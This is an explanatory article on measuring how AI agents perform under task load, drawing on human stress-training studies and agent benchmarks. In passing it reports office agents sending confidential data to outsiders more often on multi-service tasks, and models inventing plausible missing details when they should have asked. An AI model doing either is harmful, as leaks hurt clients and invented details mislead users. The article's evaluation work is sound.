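# Testing AI agents under task loading: distractors, long contexts and competing demands

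## What task loading is and why quiet practice may not carry over

Task loading means the demands on a worker beyond the task itself, such as irrelevant material, a long history, other jobs waiting and interruptions. Psychologists have studied these demands for decades in pilots and ship radar operators. They now matter in practice for AI agents too, because developers mostly test agents on one task at a time without such demands, then use them in settings where the demands are usually present. An agent here is a language model that acts in steps through tools such as a file editor or a web browser, together with the software that runs it, called the harness. The harness supplies the tools, manages the history of the work and runs the loop in which the model acts, receives the result and acts again.

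For example, an agent might be asked to find and fix a fault in a script that gives the wrong total for a month's sales. In one version, the agent works in a folder that holds only the script and one data file, and the request is the only message. In the other, the folder also holds three older copies of the script and last year's data under a nearly identical file name. Two hundred messages about other matters come before the request, and one colleague also wants a reply sent to a customer while another wants a spreadsheet tidied. The fault, the correct repair and the grader's check on the total are the same in both versions.

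The clean folder is a quiet condition, a run with one well-specified task and no other demands. The crowded folder is a loaded condition, the same task with one or more kinds of added demand, called stressors. The old copies of the script are distractors, material the task does not need but that may look relevant. The two hundred messages take up room in the context, which is all the text available to the model at a given step, up to the limit of its context window. The task's horizon, the number of dependent steps in the repair, is the same in both conditions. Two runs form a matched pair if they share the task, the requirements and the grader, and differ only in load.

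Suppose the agent repairs the script in 80 of 100 quiet runs and in 60 of 100 loaded ones. Its loss is the quiet success rate minus the loaded rate, here 20 percentage points. Its retention is the loaded rate divided by the quiet rate, here 0.75. An agent that falls from 40 successes to 20 also has a loss of 20 points, but its retention is only 0.5. A low quiet success rate also limits the possible loss. An agent that succeeds in 10 of 100 quiet runs cannot lose more than 10 points, even if it fails every loaded run. Both figures are meaningless if the load has made the task impossible, for example because someone deleted the right data file while adding the wrong ones. The evaluation therefore needs a solvability check, a test that the loaded task can still be completed correctly.

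### The question in human training

An agent's score in the clean folder may not predict its score in the crowded one. Driskell and Johnston (1998), in *Stress Exposure Training*, raised a similar concern with people who train military crews and emergency workers. Most training takes place in a quiet classroom under predictable conditions because people learn best there. But the work may take place amid noise, alarms and deadlines, and skills learned in the classroom may transfer poorly.

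Task load is "the pressure or demand of performing multiple tasks". It can rise because new tasks arrive, as when an air traffic controller goes from watching one aircraft to watching several, or because there is more to attend to, as when a worker has to monitor a display while alarms sound and people run about. The definition has to be somewhat wider for AI agents, since stale files and a long history burden a run even when only one task is pending. One illustration of task load is the 1972 crash of an Eastern Airlines jet near Miami. A landing-gear light failed to come on during the approach, and for the next four minutes the crew were so preoccupied with the malfunction that they stopped monitoring the rest of the flight and flew into the ground. The crash fairly illustrates the failure that trainers worry about, although it was an accident and not an experiment. The crew divided their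 attention badly, and a test of each flying task on its own would probably have missed that problem.

Driskell and Johnston's remedy, stress exposure training, has three phases. In the first, the information phase, trainers explain why the training matters, which stressors to expect, how stress is likely to feel and affect the work, and what a person can do about it. Driskell and Johnston cite a 1996 experiment by Inzana and colleagues in which people received either general instructions or this kind of preparation before a computer-based decision task. Under high stress, the prepared group reported less anxiety and made fewer errors.

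The second phase builds skills. Some lessons aim to make a skill hard to disrupt, mainly through overlearning, which means continuing to drill after first becoming proficient. Others assume that attention narrows under stress and teach trainees to compensate by returning their attention to the task after a distraction, sharing time between tasks and deciding which task comes first. In the third phase, trainees practise these skills in a simulation while the stressors increase gradually, so that early exposure does not interfere with learning. The content of every phase depends on the job. Work in a naval operations room, for example, calls for practice with auditory distraction and time pressure.

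Driskell and Johnston warn that if stress changes which behaviour is correct, drilling in quiet conditions strengthens the wrong response.

### Evidence that quiet practice falls short

They support this warning with an experiment that Zakay and Wooler published in 1984. Sixty people made buying decisions with and without training, and with and without time pressure. The training taught them to judge each option on several attributes and let strength on one make up for weakness on another. Training improved decisions made without time pressure. Decisions made under time pressure were significantly worse, and training did not improve them, so a test run only without time pressure would have missed the training's failure.

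The training may have failed because judging every option on every attribute takes time, and the deadline did not leave enough. Driskell and Johnston describe a later study, by Johnston, Driskell and Salas, that fits this explanation. People trained to consider few alternatives, search unsystematically and decide fast did better on a realistic decision task than people who used a more analytic strategy. So Zakay and Wooler's participants may have learned a sound method that did not suit the loaded condition. That is a narrower finding than a general failure of quiet practice, but it is still a problem for testers, because the method that scores best in quiet conditions may be unusable under load.

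The second study Driskell and Johnston rely on is Damos, Bittner, Kennedy and Harbeson (1981), which they cite for the claim that even extensive practice on two tasks separately does not seem to help when people later perform them together. Schneider and Detweiler (1987), in *The Role of Practice in Dual-Task Performance*, describe the study in more detail, and their description supports only the weaker claim that separate practice leaves a great deal to learn. Participants had already had 15 sessions on each of two kinds of tracking alone, and 15 more on the two kinds combined. They then performed two tracking tasks at once, one with each hand, for about 15 minutes a day over 15 working days. Performance on the pair rose sharply over the first four days and was still rising at the end, when it had reached roughly the level of someone with three sessions of single-task practice. Separate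 practice may still have helped, since Schneider and Detweiler mention no comparison group that went without it, and the earlier practice on a combined task makes its effect harder to isolate.

Rieck, Ogden and Anderson (1980), in *An Investigation of Varying Amounts of Component-Task Practice on Dual-Task Performance*, ran a more direct test. Each participant had four three-minute practice trials. Some spent all four on a tracking task alone, some on tracking combined with crossing out digits, and others on a mixture. Everyone then performed tracking together with a new reaction-time task. According to Schneider and Detweiler, the amount of combined practice explained 28 to 35% of the variance in later two-task performance, and the amount of single-task practice explained 2%. Twelve minutes is very little practice, and Schneider and Detweiler caution against making too much of the result,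 but they find it suggestive because the benefit appeared on a pair of tasks that nobody had rehearsed together.

For someone designing a test, the most instructive of these older experiments is probably one by Bahrick and Shelly from 1958, which Schneider and Detweiler also review. Participants practised a visual reaction task over 25 sessions, with a hearing task added in sessions 3, 14 and 25. This gave each participant scores with and without the added task at three stages of skill. In session 3, the added task cut performance by 15% in the group whose visual stimuli were most consistent, and by as much as 40% in the group whose stimuli were least consistent. By session 14, the smaller drop had shrunk to about 8%, while the larger one was still about 40%. Ten more sessions of practising the visual task alone did not reduce the drop further for any group. Quiet practice therefore carried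 over in part when the stimuli were regular, but hardly at all when they were irregular.

In an experiment by Schneider and Fisk (1984), participants spent seven or eight sessions learning to spot words from given categories in two versions of the task. In the consistent version, the same words always called for the same response, while in the inconsistent version they did not. When the experimenters added a search for digits, detection of the words fell by 45% in the consistent version and by 49% in the inconsistent one. After four more sessions of doing both searches together, detection returned to its single-task level in the consistent version but did not recover in the inconsistent one. Schneider and Detweiler take this as evidence against the theory that practice makes each component automatic and that automatic components then combine freely.

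They offer their own explanation, drawn from a computer simulation of how people acquire skill. In the simulation, training on two tasks brought out seven adjustments that training on one task did not. These included dropping or postponing a task, giving up strategies that demand too much work, and alternating between tasks. A learner with only one task has no chance to practise any of these.

Some people can combine tasks with almost no loss of performance. Pianists in a 1972 study by Allport, Antonis and Reynolds played from sheet music while repeating aloud a text they were hearing, and by their second session they did both about as well as either alone. Two people studied by Spelke, Hirst and Neisser read stories much worse at first when they took dictation at the same time, but after six weeks of practice they could do both with no loss of reading speed or comprehension. So a score from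 quiet conditions does not always overstate what a person can do under load. But the readers closed the gap by practising under load, and an observer could not have predicted from their early single-task scores how long that would take.

Load may also change how people rank against each other, which the size of the drop does not show. If load lowered everyone's score by the same amount, a quiet test would still rank people correctly. In 1976, North and Gopher had people perform three tasks, first singly and then in pairs. The correlations between single-task and paired scores were generally low, and Schneider and Detweiler conclude that single-task performance is a poor predictor of multiple-task performance. They add that, in studies by Damos and by Damos and Lintern, multiple-task scores predicted success in flight training better than single-task scores did. For anyone choosing between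 candidates, a changed ranking is arguably worse than a uniform drop, because no fixed correction can restore the right order.

### What stress training achieves

Practice under stress should narrow any gap that quiet practice leaves. The evidence that it does is encouraging but rather thin. *The Effect of Stress Inoculation Training on Anxiety and Performance* (Saunders, Driskell and colleagues, 1996) pooled 37 studies with 1,837 participants. Therapists developed stress inoculation training for phobias, and later used it for pain and anger. It is the forerunner of Driskell and Johnston's model and has the same three phases. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, the correlation between having the training and doing better was .509 for anxiety about a specific performance such as a speech or an exam, .373 for general anxiety at the time, and .296 for performance itself.

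Driskell and Johnston cite this analysis as support for their three-phase format, but it only partly supports it. A correlation of .296 corresponds to about 9% of the variance. Only 11 of the 70 statistical tests in the pool measured performance, and only one of those came from outside the laboratory. More training sessions lowered anxiety further but did not raise performance further. The third phase, practice under gradually rising stress, matters most here, but Saunders and colleagues could not assess it because too few studies had used it. They did find that trainees who acted out their new skills gained more in performance (.476) than trainees who only imagined doing so (.157).

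The difference between feeling better and performing better comes up throughout the literature. Driskell and Mullen (1995), in *Simulation and Training for Stress Environments*, summarised a series of such pooled analyses for the US Army. Relaxation training reliably reduced anxiety, but the data were too limited to show whether it improved performance.

*Pressure Training for Performance Domains*, a more recent analysis by Low, Sandercock and colleagues, is more relevant because it covers only studies in which people physically practised a skill under pressure. There were 14 such studies, ten in sport and four in police shooting, with 394 participants in total. On a later test under pressure, the pressure-trained groups did better than the comparison groups by 0.85 standard deviations, or by 0.67 once Low and colleagues had removed one extreme study (95% confidence interval 0.41 to 0.94).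 The comparison groups had practised just as much without pressure, so extra practice cannot explain the difference. In one of the police studies, the pressure-trained group's shots were 14% more accurate. The studies averaged 28 participants each. Only one checked whether the benefit lasted after training ended, and nearly all tested people under the same staged pressures they had trained with.

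*Stress Training Improves Performance During a Stressful Flight* (McClernon, McCauley and colleagues, 2011) tested whether stress training in a simulator improved flying in a real aircraft. The researchers randomly assigned 30 people with no flying experience to two groups, and both groups learned to hold a heading and make turns in a flight simulator. One group then heard three pieces of advice (breathe normally, ignore distractions, watch the flight limits), sat for five minutes with one foot in ice water, and flew the simulator for ten minutes with the foot still in. The other group flew the same ten minutes without the ice water. After a short break, each participant made ten turns on instruments in a real light aircraft. The aircraft's data showed that the stress-trained group flew more smoothly, and flight instructors who did not know which training each participant had received rated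 that group higher. On each measure, the training accounted for about a fifth of the variance between participants.

Reported stress in the air did not differ between the groups. McClernon and colleagues infer that the trainees had learned to keep to the task while feeling as stressed as the others. The comparison group had neither the advice nor the ice water, so their effects cannot be separated. The test flight came minutes after the training, so it is unknown how long the benefit lasts.

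Flying does not involve ice water, so the result suggests that people can carry something over from one stressor to another. Driskell, Johnston and Salas (2001) tested this in *Does Stress Training Generalize to Novel Settings?* In one experiment, people who had trained under noise performed under time pressure, and vice versa. In the other, people trained on one task and then performed a different one under stress. The gains from training held in both experiments.

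This seems to conflict with the two-task research, where the ability to share time between tasks looks specific to the tasks involved. Driskell and Johnston themselves advise that people who will perform tasks together on the job should practise them together in training. Both findings could be true, because coping with noise and coping with a deadline may take much the same skill, while reading during dictation and tracking with two hands take different skills. The evidence on one side is a laboratory study that used noise and time pressure as stressors, and on the other a handful of small experiments, which is too little to decide the matter. Low and colleagues list the question as open because the studies they pooled tested only the skills that people had practised.

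### What does not carry over to AI agents

The human studies suggest testing whether an AI agent's performance in quiet conditions predicts its performance under load. Testers can do this the same way, by keeping the task fixed, adding the demand, and comparing performance. Bahrick and Shelly's use of three loaded sessions and North and Gopher's use of correlations are both worth copying. But the results of the human studies are not evidence about AI agents, because the explanations for them depend on things that a language model lacks.

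Driskell and Johnston define stress as a process in which a person judges that demands exceed resources and suffers physical, psychological, behavioural or social effects as a result. Hearts race, hands tremble, and people begin to divide their attention between the task and worry about themselves, which is partly why performance falls. A model has no physiology and no anxiety to manage, so much of the training programme does not apply to it. Telling a model how stress will feel serves no purpose, and the strongest effects that Saunders and colleagues found, those on anxiety, have no counterpart in models. Telling an agent that the client is furious and the deadline is in ten minutes may well change what it does, but the message works as more text in the context.

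Comparing an agent's decline to human tiredness is also misleading. A person does worse at the end of a long shift because the body needs rest, whereas an agent that does worse after several hours has typically accumulated a long context. If the harness restarts the agent with a short context, the earlier hours have no effect. Two-handed tracking is hard for people partly because one nervous system has to control both hands, but that limit is not evidence about how a model handles two requests in one context window. The word "attention" can mislead too. In a language model, it refers to a calculation that weights parts of the context against each other, and the finding that human attention narrows under stress is no reason to expect the same of that calculation. Research on people also gives no warning of demands that a person would hardly notice but that may trouble a model.

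The human research is also mostly about training, whereas a test of an agent usually measures the model as it is. People learn from every trial, so Bahrick and Shelly could never give the same person the quiet session and the loaded session from an identical starting point. An ordinary agent's model does not change between runs. If the harness also clears any notes or memory files from the last run, a tester can repeat both halves of a matched pair from the same start as often as the budget allows.

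## Deciding what the test is for and which demands are realistic

### Best effort and ordinary work

Some tests should use a clean folder. If a developer wants to know whether a model could help someone build a weapon, stale files and failing tools would lower the score and make the model look safer than it is, because a determined user could clear them away. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, note that many leading developers have committed to choosing their safeguards according to measured capabilities. A test for that purpose should remove every obstacle that is not part of the danger itself. But an office that plans to let an agent answer its mail needs to know how often the agent will succeed on an ordinary morning, so its test has to include the obstacles.

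Personnel psychologists call these maximum and typical performance. Cronbach drew the distinction for tests in 1960, and Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli applied it to performance at work in 1988. According to Klehe and Anderson's *Working Hard and Working Smart* (2007), people show maximum performance when they know someone is evaluating them, accept an instruction to do their best, and work for a short enough time to stay focused. They show typical performance over longer periods, when they are hardly aware of being watched and nobody has asked for special effort.

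Klehe and Anderson had 138 students look up product prices on two retailers' websites for 90 minutes. About halfway through, an experimenter came in and watched for five minutes. The students spent 82% of that time on the task, compared with 70% before and 59% afterwards. They entered 0.87 correct prices a minute while watched, and 0.65 and 0.70 in the two unwatched periods. The students' ranking also changed somewhat. Scores in the two unwatched periods correlated at .73, but watched scores correlated with them at .65 and .49.

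Klehe and Anderson put the gap down mainly to motivation. This limits the analogy, since there is no reason to think that an agent works less hard when the experimenter leaves the room. For agents, the extra effort comes from the testers. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts a definition on which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried", and testers have to create the conditions for that. METR, the evaluation nonprofit where Kwa and colleagues did their work, says on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that it chooses a suitable harness for each model on a small set of practice tasks, fixes spurious failures, and checks afterwards that the model had a large enough budget. Two of the models in Kwa and colleagues' 2025 paper each received two to three engineer-weeks of this tuning. An office that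 buys an agent off the shelf will probably do none of this, so a test of typical performance should use the harness as the office will run it.

The purpose of the test also affects how to read a failure. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a child who fails a test of reasoning about other people's beliefs because she misunderstood the wording. Similarly, an agent that fails a loaded run may still have the skill. That possibility matters a great deal to someone assessing danger, but much less to the office, because the customer has not had a reply whether or not the agent has the skill.

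### Which human stressors have a counterpart

People who train crews for stressful work worry about noise, time pressure, multitasking, fatigue and fear. Of these, noise has the closest counterpart in agents. The counterpart is irrelevant text, which reaches the model through the same channel as the task.

An agent can face time pressure from a deadline in a message or from a limit on computing time or tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). A deadline directly affects the score only if the grader counts a late result as a failure. A limit on computing time or tokens can end the run before the work is done. If an office always imposes such a limit, it belongs in both the quiet and loaded conditions, and it becomes a stressor only when the tester tightens it.

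Multitasking corresponds to queues of requests and interruptions. *Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) groups these with deadlines and slow replies under "temporal structure", one of six conditions that make work in organisations hard even when the task is simple. Its example is a personnel clerk who has to establish employees' service dates after a merger. The calculation is trivial, but the facts are spread over a handbook, a merger agreement and several people, some sources conflict, and a deadline is close. Barres and colleagues used a language model to code 522 prominent benchmarks and found that only 118 (23%) were described as including any of the six conditions. The share was higher among benchmarks published in 2026, at 42 of 129 (33%). Even so, a tester who copies the demands in existing benchmarks will probably miss much of what happens in an office.

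Human fatigue corresponds only loosely to an agent's growing history and accumulated errors. When the history nears the limit of the context window, many harnesses compact it by replacing older material with a summary. In two case studies in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents lost track of their instructions during compaction. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) compared runs on GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants, and found that failed runs had longer average contexts than successful ones in all four model configurations. In one configuration, the averages were 64,700 tokens for failures and 45,600 for successes. On a set of software tasks, however, one model's successful runs had the longer contexts (82,200 tokens against 72,300). Even where failed runs have longer contexts, the failure may have lengthened the context, because a struggling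 agent takes more turns. Logs can't show which caused which, but a matched pair can, because the tester sets the length of the history before the run begins.

Fear has no established counterpart in AI models. If users send threats or desperate pleas, a tester can include them in the test as they are, without assuming anything about what the model feels.

The human list is therefore a reasonable start, but it leaves out demands that matter for agents, such as a tool that returns half a file. Intuitions about what is hard can also mislead. Kwa and colleagues took a task that involved finding a fact in a set of research files and replaced the file and folder names with meaningless ones. This slowed people down, from 24 minutes to 53, but the success rate of o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, rose from 34% to 50%. The original request mentioned "the AR report", and o1 often searched for exactly that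 phrase, failed to find it because the file had a slightly different name, and guessed. The new request left the phrase out, and o1 searched more widely. Because the request and the file names changed together, the comparison can't isolate the effect of either, but it is a good reason to check a list of demands against what agents do.

### Getting the list from records of use

An office that already uses an agent, or has people doing the same job, can build its list of demands from their records. The tester draws a random sample of perhaps 200 tasks, including failed and abandoned ones. The tester reads each task from request to result and labels every demand in it, such as an old version of the file or a request that arrived halfway through. A second person labels some of the same tasks to check that the labels are consistent. The tester then counts how many tasks contain each demand, estimates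 how much harm it does, and keeps the demands that are common or harmful.

How common a problem appears depends heavily on whether it is counted per tool call, per task or per person. *Agents for Everyone* (2026) gives counts from a four-hour workshop in which non-technical people used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The agent used a tool wrongly or got an error in 57 of 5,816 tool calls, about 1%. If errors fell independently, a task of 50 calls would have a roughly 40% chance of containing at least one. Compaction affected 32 of the 37 active participants, even though the context window held a million tokens. Participants did four exercises in one long session, which is not typical office use, so these figures help identify problems to test for but don't show how often to expect them elsewhere.

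Common demands do not always hurt performance. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) examined agents working in ServiceNow, a business software platform, and found platform errors about as often in successful tasks as in failed ones. The agents generally recovered. *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (2026) points out that an agent repairing software may trigger a failure on purpose to reproduce a bug or test a guess, so a simple count of error messages overstates how unreliable the tools are.

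A count can also be too low when a tool call appears to succeed but some of the information is missing and neither the agent nor the user is notified. *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) audited 15 scientific tools for such cases. An ordinary log doesn't mark these calls as failures, so a tester can find them only by comparing a sample of tool results with the original files or records.

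Once the tester has a rough idea of how much each demand lowers success, they can multiply that loss by the demand's frequency to get the expected loss across all tasks. Suppose that unrelated attachments appear in 60% of tasks and lower success on those tasks by 3 percentage points, while the file service fails in 2% of tasks and lowers success on those by 40 points. The attachments then lower overall success by 1.8 points and the failures by 0.8. This method works well enough for mistakes that someone can correct the next day, but it understates the importance of rare mistakes that nobody can undo, such as sending one client's file to another. The tester should keep demands that could cause such mistakes, even if their expected loss is small.

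It also helps to record how much of each demand was present. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) illustrates this with an athlete who can jump two metres and now faces a three-metre jump. The amount matters in agent tests too, so the label "unrelated messages: 200" is much more useful than "unrelated messages: yes".

Any such list can miss demands for two reasons. First, a demand that appears in none of 200 sampled tasks may still occur in up to about 1.5% of all tasks (the 95% upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the sample size). Second, records cover only the work people chose to give the agent. The questionnaire in *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) asks users how likely they are to delegate similar tasks after an agent has failed. If users stop delegating such tasks, the hardest conditions will gradually disappear from the logs, so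 it is worth asking staff what they no longer give the agent.

### The ten categories in AgentNoiseBench

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used much the same procedure for *AgentNoiseBench*. They combined hand labelling with frequency counts on large-scale logs of people using agents, and looked for disturbances that were both common and damaging. They arrived at five user-side categories and five tool-side ones.

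On the user's side, ambiguous instructions leave out something the agent needs, as when a manager writes "send her the report" and two women have asked for one. Inconsistent instructions contradict each other during a conversation. Redundant information is irrelevant background in the request. Topic drift occurs when the user's main request shifts during the conversation. In boundary probing, the user deliberately tests the limits of what the agent knows.

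On the tool side, an execution failure means a tool returns no valid response, for example because a service is down. Incomplete responses have missing or cut-off data, and erroneous outputs contain false or inconsistent facts. Misleading signals are content that can lead the agent to reason incorrectly. Tools can also return redundant information, such as forty search results when only one is relevant.

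Not all ten suit a matched pair. Redundant information suits one best, whichever side it comes from. Execution failures and incomplete responses are suitable if the agent can try again or get the data another way, and erroneous or misleading outputs are suitable if it can check them against something reliable. Ambiguity, contradiction and topic drift are harder to use because they can change the correct outcome. If the request no longer identifies the recipient, the best response may be to ask, and a grader that looks for a sent report would mark that as a failure. Such cases still deserve their own test. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a synthesis of 27 papers, describes a study in which models tended to invent plausible values for missing details when they should have asked. Boundary probing is probably best left out of a loading test, since it is a different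 request and not an added demand on the same one.

The categories of disturbance came from logs, but a language model wrote the individual disturbances. Wang and colleagues tuned the model's instructions so that the disturbances would hurt a strong reference agent's performance as much as possible while leaving the task solvable. The average accuracy drop they report, 20.8%, therefore reflects hard examples of realistic problems, and typical examples may well do less harm. The main text also gives no count for any category, so testers who borrow the list will need their own frequencies.

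### METR's messiness ratings

Kwa and colleagues at METR listed 16 "messiness" factors that they expected to distinguish real work from METR's existing tasks and to affect how agents perform. Two contractors and a researcher then marked which factors were present in each of about a hundred software and research tasks. A task's score was the number of factors present.

Several factors concern the agent's surroundings: whether the environment may change while the agent works, whether the task may require real-time coordination, whether a limited resource may run out, and whether an opponent may exploit mistakes. Others concern how hard errors are to undo or detect: whether a mistake is likely to be irreversible, and whether the agent can easily reset its work, tell its own effects from other causes, and readily check its answer. Three concern scoring: whether people do part of it, whether its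 criteria are partly hidden, and whether the result must serve a purpose that the instructions do not spell out. The remaining five are whether the task comes from real life, whether the situation is novel, and whether the agent must seek out information, modify itself, or improve itself.

The average score was 3.2 out of 16, and no task scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Agents did worse on messier tasks than task length would predict, and each extra factor lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points. However, agents improved at a similar rate on the messier and cleaner halves of the tasks. On tasks that take people less than an hour, success rates in both halves rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025. The newest models in the comparison, including o3, date from spring 2025, so the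 success rates are well out of date.

The finding about progress is useful, but it applies only to the range of messiness in METR's tasks. Even the messier half was fairly clean, so equal progress on both halves does not show how fast agents were improving on tasks that would score 12. Kwa and colleagues add that they chose the factors partly because they expected them to be difficult for the models of the time, which may exaggerate the link between messiness and failure. Messy tasks can also differ from clean ones in more than load. A task with hidden scoring criteria, for example, has different requirements, so comparing the two halves cannot show how much less often a given agent would succeed if someone added a demand to the same task.

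Nathan Witkin reads the same analysis much more harshly in *Against the METR graph*, published by Transformer. He notes, from one of METR's graphs, that no model passed 30% on the messier half of the tasks. He argues that METR should have made this its main result because the messier tasks are more realistic. He has a point about emphasis, since someone deciding whether to use an agent in 2025 needed the success rate on messy work more than the trend. But a low success rate can still be rising fast, and a figure for models from 2025 or earlier is a poor guide to agents in late 2026. Messiness is also an imperfect measure of realism, because the people who chose the messiness factors were looking for things that models found hard.

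METR concedes much of this. In January 2026 one of the paper's main authors published a METR statement on the limits of the work, which lists the differences between messy and clean tasks, well and poorly defined tasks, and tasks that do and do not depend on prior knowledge of a project. All of METR's tasks are self-contained, and none involves a back-and-forth with a person. The statement also warns against assuming that people can delegate any task shorter than a model's time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's results page, last updated in May 2026, describes the tasks as much "cleaner" than real economically valuable work and calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the current task set.

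The 16 factors are probably most useful to a test builder as a checklist to go through after reading the logs. Changing environments and irreversible mistakes are easy to overlook in a sample of 200 tasks, because most of the time nothing goes wrong.

### A worked example

Suppose an office wants an assistant to answer mail and to find, edit and send files. Its staff label the demands in 200 past tasks. The test includes any demand that appears in at least 20 of those tasks, and any rarer demand that could cause lasting harm. The counts in the table are invented to show the method, and a real office would have to use its own.

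| Demand (human stressor) | Evidence | Tasks out of 200 (invented) | Include? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated mail and old file versions (noise) | Wang and colleagues identified redundant information from logs | 120 | Yes |
| Other requests waiting or arriving mid-task (multitasking) | Barres and colleagues count it among the conditions of organisational work, without a rate | 70 | Yes |
| Long history and compaction (fatigue, loosely) | 32 of 37 workshop participants in *Agents for Everyone* | 50 | Yes |
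| Deadline (time pressure) | Barres and colleagues, without a rate | 24 | Yes, and grade late work as a failure |
| Token limit (time pressure) | The office's own settings | 200 | Use the normal limit in both conditions |
| Mail or file tool fails visibly (none) | Wang and colleagues; errors or misuse in about 1% of calls in *Agents for Everyone* | 30 | Yes, with a working retry |
| Tool returns part of a file without warning (none) | Singh and colleagues describe the problem | Unknown, since logs miss it | Yes, in a few runs where the agent can detect the gap |
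| Colleague edits the file during the task (none) | Kwa and colleagues list changing environments as a messiness factor | 4 | Yes, because the agent could overwrite the colleague's work |
| Contradictory instructions (none) | Wang and colleagues identified them from logs | 22 | In a separate test, because the correct outcome may change |
| Threats or pleading (fear) | No established counterpart | 1 | No |

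## Building matched quiet and loaded runs

Once the office has its list of demands, it needs to find out how much each one lowers the agent's success. For each demand, the tester builds matched pairs of quiet and loaded runs and gives both runs in a pair the same budget, so that only the load differs. Any other difference could explain a lower score on the loaded run.

### Removing the load should leave the quiet run

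Chang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Switch-SWE*, state this rule precisely enough for a program to check it. Their benchmark tests whether coding agents can return to an unfinished repair after working on other repairs in the same software project. Each main task arrives as a series of requests reconstructed from the project's history, such as a bug report followed by changes that reviewers asked for. In the quiet session, the agent receives these requests one after another and then a request to submit. In the loaded session, requests from four other unfinished tasks come in between. For a main task A and other tasks B to E, the schedules might be:

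- Quiet: A1, A2, A3, submit A
- Loaded: A1, B1, C1, D1, E1, A2, B2, C2, D2, E2, A3, submit A

Let π_A be the operation that deletes every request that does not belong to task A. The condition is then

π_A(S_loaded) = S_quiet

Deleting the interrupting requests from the loaded schedule must leave the quiet schedule, with the same messages in the same order. A script checks this before any agent runs.

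The condition covers only the requests, so Chang and colleagues also keep the starting code, the tests and the time allowed per request the same. The quiet session also has five project folders, although the agent receives requests about only one, so the extra folders cannot explain a difference between the runs. Both runs start with clean files, an empty conversation and no memory of the other run.

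The same check works for other loads. If the load is 200 unrelated messages, deleting them should leave the context of the quiet run. The check applies only to what the tester supplies, since the agent will act differently after a distraction or a failed tool call.

Some tests change several things at once on purpose. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built AOS-Bench, which compares tasks run one at a time with the same tasks arriving in a stream on one machine. The stream also adds a shared file system, an interface for picking up tasks, extra instructions about scheduling, and competition for processors and memory. Zhu and colleagues therefore describe the difference as the penalty for moving a task into a managed workload, not for scheduling decisions alone. That figure is useful to an office that would adopt the whole arrangement, but it gives little help in deciding which part to fix.

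The choice of tasks can also create a false loss. Suppose a tester runs 200 tasks in the quiet condition, keeps the 110 that the agent solved, and runs only those under load. The agent solved some of the 110 by luck and would fail them in a second quiet run, but the tester would blame the load for those failures. The tester should choose all the tasks in advance and run each one in both conditions.

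### What different tasks cannot show

*ClawsBench* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) tested office agents on simulated versions of Gmail, Slack, Google Calendar, Google Docs and Google Drive. Thirty of its 44 tasks use one service and 14 need several. On the multi-service tasks, the success rate was 23.0 percentage points lower, and the rate of unsafe actions, such as sending confidential data to an outsider, was 10.4 points higher. Success was lower on these tasks in 28 of 33 combinations of model, harness and instructions, and unsafe actions were more frequent in 30.

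The two groups contain different tasks, so working across several services may not explain the gap between them. In one multi-service task, the agent has to read an on-call rota in a document, check the calendar for holidays, read a Slack discussion about swaps and post a new rota. No model solved it in any of the 33 combinations. It may be hard because it uses three services, or because rearranging a rota around holidays and swaps is hard anyway. The agreement across combinations does not settle this, because every combination used the same tasks. The success figures also come from only 20 tasks, 13 with one service and seven with several, so a few hard ones could account for much of the gap. Li and colleagues acknowledge the problem and call for controls of matched complexity.

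A matched version of the rota task could use the same request, correct rota and grader in both conditions. In the quiet condition, one document would hold the rota, the holidays and the discussion of swaps. In the loaded condition, the same facts would be split across three services. The loaded version would need more tool calls, but that is part of the demand under test.

### Solvability under load

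The usual way to check that a task is solvable is to run a reference solution, a known correct answer, through the grader. Zhu and colleagues required every reference solution to get full marks in the combined environment, but they tested each one separately and so missed a conflict. Three of their tasks write the answer to the same file, and five of the ten medium-sized workloads contain two of these tasks. The graders run after all work has ended, when the file holds only one task's answer, so an agent could not pass both. Each task passes alone, but no pair passed together in 75 runs. The conflict lowered the agents' average stream scores across all ten medium-sized workloads by at least 3.9 to 6.4 points, depending on the agent.

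The solvability check therefore has to cover the whole loaded condition. The tester carries out all the reference solutions in one workspace, in the order the tasks would arrive, and then runs all the graders.

A load can also make a task easier. All five agents scored zero on one AOS-Bench task in isolation, but between 13% and 40% in the stream. Zhu and colleagues have not established why, but they note that files from other tasks are visible in the shared workspace. To guard against this, the tester can complete every task except the main one and confirm that the main task's grader still reports a failure. The same check is worth running in the quiet condition. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a review of ten agent benchmarks in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of a set of airline booking tasks.

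Broken tasks are common even in well-known benchmarks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software repairs, are broken. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks in τ-Bench Airline, which simulates customer service. Nine conflicted with the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Removing those tasks raised the average score from 20.8% to 40.0% on a measure that requires an agent to succeed in all five attempts at a task.

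An agent fails an unsolvable task in both runs of a matched pair, so such tasks can make a real loss look smaller without creating a false one. If half the tasks are unsolvable, a 20-point loss on the sound tasks appears as a 10-point loss overall. Retention stays the same because both success rates halve. Tasks that even an idle agent passes also shrink the loss, but they push retention towards 1.

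### Equal budgets

Chang and colleagues allow 900 seconds for each attempt at a request in both conditions. This limit works well because the interrupting tasks do not use up the main task's time. With a single limit for the whole session, the loaded agent would work on five tasks in the time the quiet agent had for one.

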